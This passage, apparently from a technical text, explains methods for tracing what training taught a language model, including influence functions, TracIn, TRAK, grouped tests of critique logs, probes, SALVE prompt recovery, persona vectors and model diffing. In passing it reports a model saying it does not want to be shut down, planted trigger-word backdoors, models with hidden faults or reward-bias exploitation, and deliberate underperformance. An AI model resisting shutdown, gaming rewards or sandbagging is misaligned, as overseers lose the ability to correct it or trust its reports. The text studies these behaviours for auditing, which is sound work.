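Removing one example at a time can also miss the influence of near copies. Deleting one copy will probably change nothing, even though the copies together matter a great deal. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) make this objection in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Critique logs are full of near copies, since thousands of revisions refuse harmful requests in similar words. Each could look irrelevant on its own, so a developer should also test whole groups of entries.

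### Influence functions

Influence functions come from statistics. They estimate how a model would change if one example counted slightly more or less in training. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the average log-probability that the model gives to privacy-protecting answers on a set of test prompts. Let $z$ be a training example, here a prompt $x$ with its revision $r$, and let $L(z, \theta) = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x)$ be its loss, which is high when the model finds the revision unlikely. The influence of $z$ on the behaviour is

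$$I_f(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

The last term is the gradient of the example's loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the opposite direction to this gradient. $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves in each direction. Where it curves sharply, even a small movement of the weights raises that loss a lot, so the example moves them less. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, accounts for this and gives the distance that the weights would move. The first gradient converts that movement into a change in behaviour.

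Suppose a model has two weights, and raising either by 1 raises $f$ by 1, so $\nabla f = (1, 1)$. The revision's loss gradient is $(-2, -1)$, so it pushes the first weight up twice as hard as the second. But the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the other examples resist movement of the first weight four times as strongly. The influence is $2/4 + 1/1 = 1.5$, and two thirds of it comes from the second weight, even though the revision pushes that weight less. Removing the revision from a set of 10,000 examples should lower $f$ by about $1.5/10{,}000 = 0.00015$.

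The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This holds for simple classifiers, and Koh and Liang found that the estimates for one of them closely matched real retraining. Language models don't satisfy the assumption. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights also has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so a program has to approximate its inverse.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) traces the outputs of models with up to 52 billion weights to pretraining texts. One output was an assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words with the statement, such as "existing" in a passage about Anglican churches after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential text was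 a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay.

The second result doesn't necessarily identify a cause, even though it looks much more sensible. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions match real retraining poorly in neural networks, and they checked their estimates against a narrower mathematical quantity instead. They also found that influence was spread over many texts. Their study covered only pretraining, whereas a critique loop changes the model during fine-tuning.

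### Cheaper and more exact estimates

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, avoids the Hessian by following the training run itself. Whenever the program trains on an example, the behaviour measure changes by approximately the learning rate times the product of two gradients. Adding these products over a number of saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, gives

$$\text{TracIn}(z) = \sum_k \eta_k \, \nabla_\theta f(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta_k}(r \mid x)$$

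where $\theta_k$ are the weights at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate there. In an idealised version that trains on one example at a time and records every step exactly, the scores of all the examples add up to the total change over training. A statement such as "these examples account for 60 per cent of the change" then has a definite meaning.

With only a few checkpoints, the sum is approximate, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this can make the scores less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training matched the full calculation better than scores from the final checkpoint, because the gradients had become small by the end.

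TRAK, from Park and colleagues, treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights. It compresses each example's gradient into a much shorter list of random combinations of its entries, computes scores with a formula that works well for linear classifiers, and averages the scores over several models trained on random parts of the data. To test it, they trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and checked whether the scores predicted how the models' outputs would differ. TRAK did about as well as a method that needs thousands of training runs, with roughly a hundredth of the computation. The tests used image classifiers and a small language model.

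*MAGIC* (2025), by Ilyas and Engstrom, goes back through the entire training run to calculate the influence function exactly. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it explains one particular model, which is usually what an overseer is concerned with, rather than an average over possible models. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), one such calculation predicts the effect of removing any subset of the data, and these predictions have been nearly perfect. But the method only works if small changes in the data change the model smoothly and only slightly. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that the validity of the attribution scores therefore depends on the training recipe, so a developer may have to plan for attribution before training starts.

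### Grouping the log by principle

To test a critique log with any of these methods, a developer can score every example for its influence on privacy behaviour, group the entries by the principle they cite, and add up the scores in each group. For influence functions, the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' effects, as Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*.

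Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 log entries cite privacy. If the cited principle were unrelated to the scores, these entries would carry about 10 per cent of the total influence. If they instead carry 60 per cent, the concentration is $0.6/0.1 = 6$, so the average privacy entry has six times the influence of the average entry in the log. It has 13.5 times the influence of the average entry that doesn't cite privacy.

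The developer should also shuffle the principle labels many times and recalculate the share each time to see how much it varies by chance. It may vary a lot because a few examples can have very large scores.

Some scores will be negative, which can make a share of the net total misleading. Suppose the privacy entries add up to 60 units, while the others contribute 140 units towards privacy and 100 units against it. The net total is 100, so the privacy share is 60 per cent. But the privacy entries supply only 60 of the 200 units in favour, or 30 per cent, which is a threefold concentration. Reporting both percentages avoids giving a misleading impression.

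The prompts can also affect the scores. A question about a neighbour's wifi tends to attract a privacy critique, and almost any good answer to it will teach the model something about privacy. Privacy entries could therefore have high scores even if no critique had any effect. Drawing the principles at random, as Bai and colleagues did, helps if the developer then groups entries by assigned principle. The groups will contain similar prompts on average, so a large concentration of high scores in one group must come from its principle. Grouping entries by what the critique mentions would bring the problem back.

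The scores are only estimates, so the developer should confirm them by retraining. One set of runs leaves out the 1,000 privacy entries. Another leaves out 1,000 randomly chosen entries with similar prompts and revisions of similar length, but critiques citing other principles. The second set controls for the loss of a tenth of the data. These results are invented:

| Training data | Shift towards privacy, in points |
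|---|---|
| All 10,000 entries | 20 |
| Without the 1,000 privacy entries | 9 |
| Without 1,000 matched entries | 18 |

Here the privacy entries matter far more than the matched ones. If both removals had left a shift of 18 points, that would have meant either that the scores were wrong or that the remaining entries were enough to produce the same shift. The developer could distinguish these explanations by adding the privacy entries to a run without similar data and checking whether the behaviour appears.

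The predicted size of the drop is less reliable than the predicted ranking of the groups. Koh and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, ranging from 0.25 to 25 per cent of the data, and retrained each time. The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. Near copies can cause this, because removing one has little effect while the others remain. Koh and colleagues tested only simple classifiers, and they showed mathematically that the pattern need not hold in other settings. In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed a correction for large groups, which improved the estimates for linear models.

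### From the example to its critique

Even if removing the privacy entries eliminates the value change, this shows only that the examples caused it, not that their critiques did. When a developer trains on revisions alone, the critiques appear in neither the update nor the influence formula. The privacy entries might be influential because of their prompts, or because the reviser would have written about privacy even without the critiques.

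To give the critique its share, the developer has to change it and let the reviser write again. Koh and Liang give a formula for altering an example instead of removing it, which subtracts the influence of the old version from that of the new one. Let $r_i$ be the revision written after the privacy critique and $r'_i$ the one written after a child-safety critique of the same answer. For a log of $N$ entries with privacy group $P$, the predicted effect of swapping all the group's critiques is

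$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i \in P} \big[ I_f(x_i, r'_i) - I_f(x_i, r_i) \big]$$

If a swap leaves the revision the same word for word, that entry contributes zero. Before calculating any scores, a developer can therefore count the revisions that change to see how many entries could contribute.

Suppose the privacy entries carry 60 units of influence with their original critiques, and their new revisions carry 48. Then 12 of the 60 units, or 20 per cent, depend on the critiques citing privacy rather than child safety. The log would pass the grouped test with a sixfold concentration, but its critiques would account for only a small part of the change.

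Swapping critiques can change many revisions at once, so the formula may be inaccurate for the same reason it is for large groups. The four-arm experiment remains the proper test, but the formula is useful for deciding whether it is worth running, and for which principles.

### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Attribution is harder to check in reinforcement learning, where the model learns from answers it writes during training, called rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several attribution methods on a behaviour with a known cause, as part of a toolkit called BehaviorTrace. Nautiyal taught a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to respond to the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". Ten worked examples introduced the association, and a hidden bonus for some rollouts containing "QZXBT" then strengthened it.

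Retraining confirmed that the rewarded rollouts mattered. In three runs with different seeds, removing them lowered the share of test questions that produced "QZXBT" by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, while removing equally many random rollouts never changed it. There were only 20 test questions, so a drop of 0.15 is three questions. These runs also used an earlier, closely matched set-up in which the bonus applied throughout training, whereas in the main runs it applied only at the start.

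Each attribution method then ranked all the rollouts to find the rewarded ones. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked rollouts had received the bonus.

| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the behaviour's gradient | 40.4 | 38.3 | 42.1 |
| A version of TRAK | 39.9 | 38.4 | 41.5 |
| TracIn | 40.2 | 39.2 | 41.3 |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
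| Chance | 9.4 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The first three methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, did about as well. An update requires scores to differ, and the bonus made them differ, so steps that included rewarded rollouts tended to have larger gradients. The methods had identified the steps in which the model was learning something. Among those steps, no method could pick out the rewarded rollouts better than chance, because the program had stored only one gradient for each step.

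Nautiyal therefore also calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, and the results varied between runs. After correcting for the probability the model assigned to each answer, the similarity method had an AUC (0.5 is chance) of 0.49 in one run and about 0.62 in the other two. On a new batch of answers from one of those two models, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Someone who tested only one batch from one run could have concluded either that the method worked or that it didn't.

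In all three runs, the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone had a positive cosine (0.23, 0.11 and 0.29) with a target built from places where the model had actually used the word. When the target was an artificial reply that began with the word, the cosines were close to zero or negative. In a long answer, the gradient from the other tokens probably outweighs that of the few important ones, so attribution might work better on phrases than on whole answers.

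The failures are discouraging because a planted word ought to be easy to trace, although a nonsense word in a model with 1.5 billion weights is very different from a value, which may not be tied to particular tokens at all. The failures also suggest two additions to the grouped test. First, the developer should compare the privacy entries' share of influence with their share of total gradient size, since surprising revisions have large gradients whatever they teach. If the privacy entries have 50 per cent of the gradient size, 60 per cent of the influence is much less remarkable. Second, the privacy target should consist of answers that the model gives in practice, not sentences that the developer has made up. The developer should also keep the text of every training answer. Nautiyal's training logs did not include it, so the rollout-level tests had to use newly generated answers.

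Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, got more encouraging results with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Before each update, they multiplied every rollout's gradient by the gradient from a set of solutions that people preferred, much as TracIn does, and discarded rollouts with a negative score. Models with 1 to 8 billion weights usually did better on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning with this method than with ordinary PPO. Discarding half the rollouts at random didn't help in the same way. However, tracing a value change requires scores that are right about particular examples or groups, while this filtering only needs them to be right on average.

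Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o look for flawed reasoning in the mathematics rollouts. Among rollouts with correct answers, it found more flawed reasoning in those with negative scores, so attribution might help detect post-hoc rationalisation in critiques that a model is trained on. But the categories of flawed reasoning included merely skipping steps, and the rollouts with positive scores tended to have explicit step-by-step arithmetic. The scores may therefore partly measure whether an answer is written like the preferred solutions. If so, attribution could miss rationalisation by a critic that has learned to write like a good critic while judging on other grounds.

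### Removing examples and rewriting them

Supervised fine-tuning is simpler to analyse, but removing influential examples often works poorly there too. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They used influence functions, probes or a language model as judge to score each example's contribution to seven behaviours, then removed the top 10 per cent and retrained. For most behaviours, this did no better than removing examples at random, whichever scoring method they used.

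One of the behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid, which resembles the stock reassurance of the 2022 models. Only about 0.2 per cent of the training documents contained such a phrase, but removing 10 per cent of the documents didn't make the model use it less. Every behaviour except refusal appeared to some extent even after training on coding problems alone. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the behaviours as parts of an assistant's character, and that almost any fine-tuning brings this character out. If a concern for privacy belongs to the same character, a developer might produce it by training the model on logged critiques of something unrelated, such as indentation.

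The researchers had also tried the methods on a case where the cause was known. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause broad misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary ones, and used each method to choose 6,000 to remove.

| Method of choosing | Risky advice among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
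| Influence functions | 71% | 12.2% |
| Shifts in activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Influence functions, the most mathematically principled of these methods, barely beat removing examples at random. The judge, which just read the examples, did best. This is encouraging for logs of refusals, where the behaviour is visible in the text. Refusal was also the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could reduce by filtering OLMo's data, and restoring the removed kind of example to a model trained only on code brought it back. A broader change in how a model treats people may be much harder to trace.

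Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the fault lies in how examples are chosen or in what researchers then do with them. They studied whether models admit that some questions, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, have no answer. For four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they ranked the training examples using influence functions and selected the 2.5 per cent at each end. They then deleted these examples, counted them twice or rewrote their answers.

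Deleting or doubling the examples selected by influence scores had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Rewriting the answers in those examples had strong effects. The model declined to give a definite reply more often when the new answers also declined, and less often when they gave one. Rewriting randomly chosen examples had a smaller effect, so the influence scores were of some use in finding examples that affect this behavior.

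A test on refusing harmful requests gave similar results. On one benchmark, where higher scores are safer, the model scored 0.84 after ordinary training. Deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal left the score at 0.83, while rewriting them to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples the same way lowered it to 0.63. Turning examples into refusals made the model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests.

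If removing the privacy entries from a critique log has little effect, the developer shouldn't conclude that they are unimportant, because swapping the critiques may still reveal an effect. A swap rewrites the training answers, as Luo and colleagues did, but usually less drastically, since they replaced whole answers with text chosen to teach the opposite. When they recalculated the influence scores for answers rewritten to encourage the behaviour, the scores rose, as the retraining results would suggest. This provides some support for estimating a swap's effect by subtraction, at least for its direction. A developer who can't swap every critique could start with the most influential entries, but would then overestimate the effect of a typical one.

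### Probes, and groups with no reason attached

Developers can also trace a behaviour through a model's activations. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2, an earlier version of the open model, in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95 per cent of the time if the user added "no more than 50 words".

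They averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing answers to such requests. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they then calculated the difference between the preferred and rejected answers and measured how closely it aligned with that average. The fault was obvious in many of the most closely aligned pairs. In one, a user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the preferred answer supplied it while the rejected one declined. A critique of that pair might well have praised the poem for following instructions.

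Removing the 30,000 top pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78 per cent. Gradient-based scores and a language model judge did less well at this size. Once the probe was built, scoring the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. According to *Concept Influence* (2026), simple probe methods can work because they approximate an influence function whose target is a concept inside the model rather than a single test answer. But the probe works only when the behaviour is concentrated in some of the examples, which is not the case for OLMo 3's tendency to give in to wrong corrections.

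Twenty models had written the answers in the preference data. Xiao and Aranguri got the largest reduction, 84 per cent, by dropping every pair that involved any of the four models that seemed most responsible. Different ways of ranking the models gave different sets of four, so the result doesn't show with certainty which models were responsible. But as with OLMo 3, knowing which models wrote the answers helped to explain the behaviour.

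A developer can run the grouped test with any label in the log, including the author, the topic or the date. Suppose the 1,000 entries that cite privacy account for 20 per cent of the influence on privacy behaviour, twice their chance level, while 1,000 entries written by one model account for 60 per cent. The author would explain more of the change than the principle does, even though the privacy result alone might look like evidence that the critiques caused it. The developer would need to find out what that model's answers have in common before attributing any of the change to the critiques.

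## Describing in words what an update taught

Attribution methods need a behaviour to trace, so they can't help with a change that nobody has thought to look for. Developers can use other methods to try to describe in words what training taught, starting from the training data or the changed model. They can then compare the description with the critique log. If the critiques are about privacy but the description is about flattery, either the log is incomplete or the description is wrong.

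### Recovering a prompt from the data it produced

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts present a method called SALVE. They tested it mainly on subliminal learning, using number lists that a model wrote after being told to love a particular animal. Given the lists but not the instruction, SALVE searches for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write them.

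SALVE first learns a soft prompt, which consists of 128 lists of numbers put where the system prompt normally goes. Each list is like those that represent tokens inside the model. The numbers start out random, and SALVE adjusts them by gradient descent to make the training data as likely as possible, while keeping the model's weights fixed. The finished lists needn't correspond to any words, so nobody can read them.

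The program then asks the model to reply with its system prompt and nothing else. This works surprisingly often, for reasons that researchers don't understand well, but the model may also reply with something generic like "You are a helpful assistant". SALVE therefore searches for a better wording. The model writes 64 opening sentences, and the program tries each one as an ordinary system prompt, measures the loss on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. The model then writes 16 continuations of each, the program again keeps the best four, and so on for twelve rounds.

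A short proof explains why a low loss should point to the hidden instruction. Let $s^*$ be the prompt that the model had in view when it wrote the data, and suppose the developer then removed it, as in context distillation. If we put some prompt $s$ in its place, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathbb{E}_x\, H\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\big) + \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*) \,\big\|\, p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

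$H$ is the entropy, which measures how unpredictable the answers are even to someone who knows the true prompt, and it doesn't depend on $s$. The KL divergence can't be negative, and it is zero when $s$ is the true prompt. So no prompt can do better than the true one, and Hu and colleagues show that under mild conditions no other prompt does as well.

Suppose that, with the true prompt, the model's next number is 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The expected loss is 0.673. Without the prompt, both numbers are equally likely and the loss is 0.693, so the KL part is 0.020. A misleading prompt that lowers the probability of a 7 to 0.3 gives a loss of 0.865, which is much higher than the loss without a prompt.

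Hu and colleagues made datasets for four animals and ran each method five times on each. In this table, the gap is the difference in loss between no prompt and the true prompt.

| Prompt | Loss | Share of gap closed | Runs naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% | – |
| The model's default prompt | 0.516 | 6% | – |
| Written by GPT-5.4-mini from examples | 0.551 | −25% | 0 of 20 |
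| Gibberish from a gradient-based search | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 |
| The true prompt | 0.410 | 100% | – |

One of SALVE's prompts describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". GPT-5.4-mini's prompts were readable, but they were about number puzzles and fitted the data worse than no prompt. Gibberish prompts fitted much better, though a human reader could learn nothing about animals from them. A low loss therefore doesn't guarantee a meaningful description.

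### How much of the gap a logged principle closes

Hu and colleagues didn't study critique logs, but their result suggests a way to test one. The developer puts the logged principle in the system prompt, measures the loss on the training answers, and calculates the share of the gap that it closes:

$$G(s) = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\text{no prompt}) - \mathcal{L}(s)}{\mathcal{L}(\text{no prompt}) - \mathcal{L}(s^*)}$$

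Using the losses from the table, suppose a privacy principle gives a loss of 0.500. It closes 0.023 of the 0.113 gap, or about 20 per cent. Most of the original prompt's effect on the answers would then have come from something else in it, such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests.

The developer should score other principles in the same way and compare them with the 20 per cent, since even the default prompt closed 6 per cent of the gap without mentioning animals. If a child-safety principle gives a loss of 0.504, it closes 0.019 of the gap, and only the remaining 0.004 closed by the privacy principle is specific to privacy. A developer who has lost the original prompt could substitute SALVE's, but its loss is higher than the true prompt's, so the gap shrinks to 0.086 and the same privacy principle appears to close 27 per cent of it.

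The proof holds only if the model that scores the answers also wrote them, because another model might need a different prompt to write the same text. The developer must also have filtered the answers very little. The deleted instructions in *Teaching Claude Why* would suit this test well, except that the researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted temptation, so the best-fitting prompt might describe that filter.

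Finally, one shared principle must have produced all the data. The 2022 pipeline drew one of sixteen principles for each round and wrote a separate critique for every answer, so no single prompt produced all the revisions. A developer could instead give the model each first answer and score the revision with and without that answer's critique. The average rise in loss when the critique is removed would measure how much the critiques influenced the revisions, which is evidence about the second link. But this assumes that the reviser saw those critiques. If someone wrote them afterwards to match the revisions, the loss might rise just as much, and the test would show only that the critiques describe the revisions well.

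### What the data contains and what the model learns

SALVE describes the data, but a model may not learn everything in it. Two Llama models barely picked up the animal preferences from number lists, yet SALVE could identify the animals. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt during training and testing, the same models learned the preferences. If SALVE finds a privacy instruction behind a set of revisions, the developer still has to check whether the trained model protects privacy.

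Mixing in unrelated number lists weakened the learning and SALVE's results at about the same rate. SALVE was less reliable when the teacher's preference came from steering its activations rather than from a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a wording that named the animal but rejected it in favor of one with a lower loss. Hu and colleagues suspect that one prompt can capture only the strongest effects of a dataset. This limit would presumably also apply to a log with many principles.

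They also tried SALVE on 25,000 ordinary-looking preference pairs, chosen because they make a model more sycophantic. For one model, the recovered prompt included "I will only compliment you", followed by a confession of being judgmental about carbohydrates. The line about compliments reflected a real effect of the data, but the confession was made up, so developers should test each claim in such a prompt. Randomly chosen pairs almost always led to generic prompts, so SALVE doesn't seem to produce sycophantic prompts regardless of the data.

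*From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method that predicts a numerical rate instead of writing a description. In one test, it predicted that a model would show a hidden panda-related behaviour 23.2 per cent of the time, and the rate after training was 63.4 per cent. The estimate was poor but would have been a useful warning. Searching the data for keywords had predicted zero. On the same task, with a 14-billion-weight model, the prediction took 449 seconds of computing and the training took 2,519.

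### Measuring movement along known traits

Developers can also compare the model's activations before and after training. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this purpose in 2025. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes how they prompted a model to show a trait and to suppress it, then took the difference between its activations in the two cases, which gave a direction for the trait. Movement along this direction predicted how fine-tuning would change the model's personality. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that developers can screen training examples by checking how far each one departs from the model's usual activations along the direction.

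Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven such directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. They ran 115 neutral prompts through the model at each checkpoint and averaged its activations. If $\bar h_0$ is the average before training, $\bar h_k$ the average at checkpoint $k$, and $d_t$ the direction for trait $t$, the movement is

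$$\Delta_t = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0) \cdot d_t$$

A program then learned from earlier training runs to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven movements. On three new datasets, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, meaning more than 6 per cent of the graded answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of these and raised 5 false alarms. A monitor using a single "evil" persona vector missed 8 and raised 64 false alarms.

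The amount of movement alone can be a misleading sign of misalignment. Nghiem and colleagues trained models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the sensible advice caused 72 per cent as much movement as the dangerous advice but almost no misaligned answers. The full monitor mostly distinguished the two.

However, it needs recalibrating for each kind of model. A version calibrated on models with 7 to 9 billion weights missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. After recalibration on that model, it missed 16.4 per cent. It also failed when the model was misaligned before training, which matters for self-training loops because a developer may start each round with the model from the previous round.

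A developer could build a privacy vector and check whether training on privacy critiques moves the model along it. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) reports that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so a model that has only learned to refuse more often might also move along the privacy vector. The developer should therefore also measure movement along a refusal vector, and test the model on cases where respect for privacy doesn't call for refusal, such as when a user has lost the password to his own router.

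### Reading the difference between two models

Persona vectors only reveal changes along directions that someone has chosen in advance. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a method that doesn't require choosing a direction. They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote made its text resemble the fine-tuning data. For instance, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke with talk of high-growth stocks.

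An AI agent received these results and could also send each model up to five prompts. Across 33 fine-tuned models, it identified the broad purpose of the training in 91 per cent of cases and got much of the detail right in 30 per cent. For an agent that could only chat with the models, the figures were 39 and 1 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The first agent also worked out, from the activation differences alone, that a model trained on number lists had acquired a preference for cats.

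The traces are strong because the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Training that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Bai and colleagues trained on revisions mixed with ordinary helpful answers. This method might find nothing in such a model even if its values had changed, so a blank result wouldn't show that the log was complete.

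Another approach, the crosscoder, learns a shared dictionary of features from the activations of both models, which researchers can search for features that only one model uses. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some of these apparent differences come from how researchers train the dictionary. It also describes an experiment in which researchers took a mix of secure and insecure code and removed the half closest to features for toxic text. The number of misaligned answers after training fell from 87 to 57, about the same drop as when a language model chose what to remove.

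*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports few false positives for a version designed for narrow fine-tuning. However, in its comparison of methods, a false positive means that a method found no feature that passes a causal test, which most people would call a miss. An auditor also needs to know how often the method reports a change that didn't happen. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends the technique as a first step, followed by other tests.

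Comparing what the models write may be simpler. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a language model read two models' answers to the same prompts and suggested how they differed. Its suggestions held up on new prompts about as well as those from a feature-based method. A developer with a small budget could start with this method, using prompts on subjects the critiques never mention.

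### Training a model to describe its own changes

Researchers can also train models to report what fine-tuning has taught them. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 small weight changes, each of which made a model favour a different topic, but only after a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a changed model name its topic. On changes that weren't used to train the adapter, the models' answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the correct topic, compared with 1.21 when the changed models were asked without the adapter. A second adapter enabled models to summarise news stories they had learned through fine-tuning. But an adapter trained for one of these tasks was essentially useless for the other.

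In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on more varied behaviours and got broader results. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden faults such as flattery or secret political loyalties. An AI investigator with access to the adapter and ten guesses per model identified the fault 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next best tool. The adapter's lead may be very small, because *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.0 per cent for its best tool, which has the model continue pieces of raw text and doesn't examine its internals.

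Another test used a model that had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a reward model. With the adapter attached, it reported 16 of 52 such behaviours, compared with 2 without it. Its reports left out the purpose all the behaviours shared, which was to get high scores. This is a serious gap for anyone checking a critique log, because that purpose would best predict what the model does next.

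Shenoy and colleagues also report that adapters often produce false positives, describing behaviours from their own training that the model doesn't have. In one experiment, 33.0 per cent of the adapter's responses described a model as deliberately underperforming when it was, and 15.8 per cent did so when it wasn't. One such response therefore roughly doubles the odds that the model is deliberately underperforming. A developer who had put the chance at 10 per cent would raise it to about 19 per cent. Asking again would add less than the first answer, since the same model is likely to repeat the same mistake.

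In these studies, someone had planted the behaviour. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, studied unplanned changes, which is closer to the problem of completeness. They collected 213 fine-tuned models published by others and compared how readily each one and its original model complied with harmful requests. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, such as privacy or cyberattacks. The table shows the percentage of correct reports on models the adapter hadn't seen.

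| Method | Qwen, familiar categories | Qwen, new categories | Gemma, familiar categories | Gemma, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common answer | 64.6 | 48.4 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9 | 22.3 | 29.4 | 31.8 |
| A probe on its activations | 66.4 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 47.1 |
| Yoshida and colleagues' adapter | 72.6 | 56.3 | 60.6 | 51.9 |

Without an adapter, the models did worse than the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. The adapter helped, but for Gemma on new categories it barely beat giving the same answer every time. An unexpected side effect of self-training is by definition new, so the weakest results, those on new categories, are the most relevant here.

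### Whether to believe the model's account

A model that hasn't been trained to describe its preferences may describe them poorly even when it has learned them well. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a 32-billion-weight model to make choices for 100 fictional customers, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each customer had randomly chosen preferences about things like noise and price, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The model saw only which products the customers chose, and nobody trained it to describe the preferences.

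At an early checkpoint, the model's choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its descriptions correlated only about 0.25 with its own choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had learned to choose well long before it could accurately describe how it was choosing. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but they tended to describe the opposite of what they did.

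Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a way to tell whether a model's descriptions were accurate without reading them. For 32 pairs of models, they measured which parts of the newly trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The overlap averaged 0.34 in models that described themselves accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. The first link needs this kind of evidence too, since it bears on whether a statement and a decision have a common cause. So far the evidence covers only simple preferences over five attributes.

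Other evidence for self-knowledge is weaker than it first appears. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels calculated from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did just as well, so the models could have predicted the labels without using information about their internal states. The researchers also tested whether models could detect tampering with their activations. Four open models often reported tampering when the researchers had changed only the prompt.

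A trained model's account of what it learned deserves trust to the extent that similar accounts have been right about models whose training was known. A developer can apply this standard without settling whether models can introspect, just as we trust a thermometer because we have compared it with known temperatures. By this standard, current accounts can suggest behaviours to test, but a model's statement that it now cares about privacy shouldn't count for much more than the critiques do. After training on thousands of answers about privacy, a model may produce that statement because it sounds like those answers.

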